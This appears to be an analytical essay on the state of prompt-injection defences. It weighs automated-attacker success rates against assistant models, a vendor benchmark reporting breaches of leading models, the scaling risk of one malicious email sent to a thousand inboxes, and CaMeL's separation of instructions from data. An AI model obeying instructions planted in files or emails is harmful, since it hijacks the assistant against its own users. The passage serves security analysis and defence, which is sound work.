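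These are real gains, but "solved" is too strong. In Gray Swan's coding tests of the same Opus 5, the company's older automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. A newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%, so the low rate had depended largely on the attacker. Anthropic's detectors reduced the newer attacker's rate to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* likewise reports successful attacks on the leading models from every provider, including one Gemini 4 model that no other known benchmark had broken. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding such failures, but one successful attack is enough to refute a claim that a model is immune.

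Anthropic replies that the stronger coding attacker is a stress test. That attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every failure. These differences are a good reason not to read 90.93% as the chance that a malicious file will succeed. But Anthropic also notes that attackers can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, an advantage the tests don't capture.

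Suppose that each copy has a 0.1% chance of success, the rate for a single attempt on Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's benchmark. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In reality the outcomes would be closely related, because many recipients would use the same assistant. The attacker might get nothing from the thousand emails or get into a large share of the inboxes at once. A company that runs the assistant for millions of people can't reasonably regard a rate of 0.1% as low, even if an individual user can.

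The optimists' better argument is that the model itself doesn't have to be immune. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates instructions from data in ordinary software, much as a parameterised query does, and can guarantee that a document won't add a step to the plan. David C doubts that a model can ever be made reliable on its own, but CaMeL doesn't require that, and he cites it with approval. The two sides therefore disagree less than it first seems.

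It looks possible to fully prevent unauthorised actions in systems that do a limited range of tasks under well-written policies. There is no comparable design for preventing false or slanted answers, which are the main risk for an ordinary chatbot that accepts any file and summarises it. For such cases, David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.
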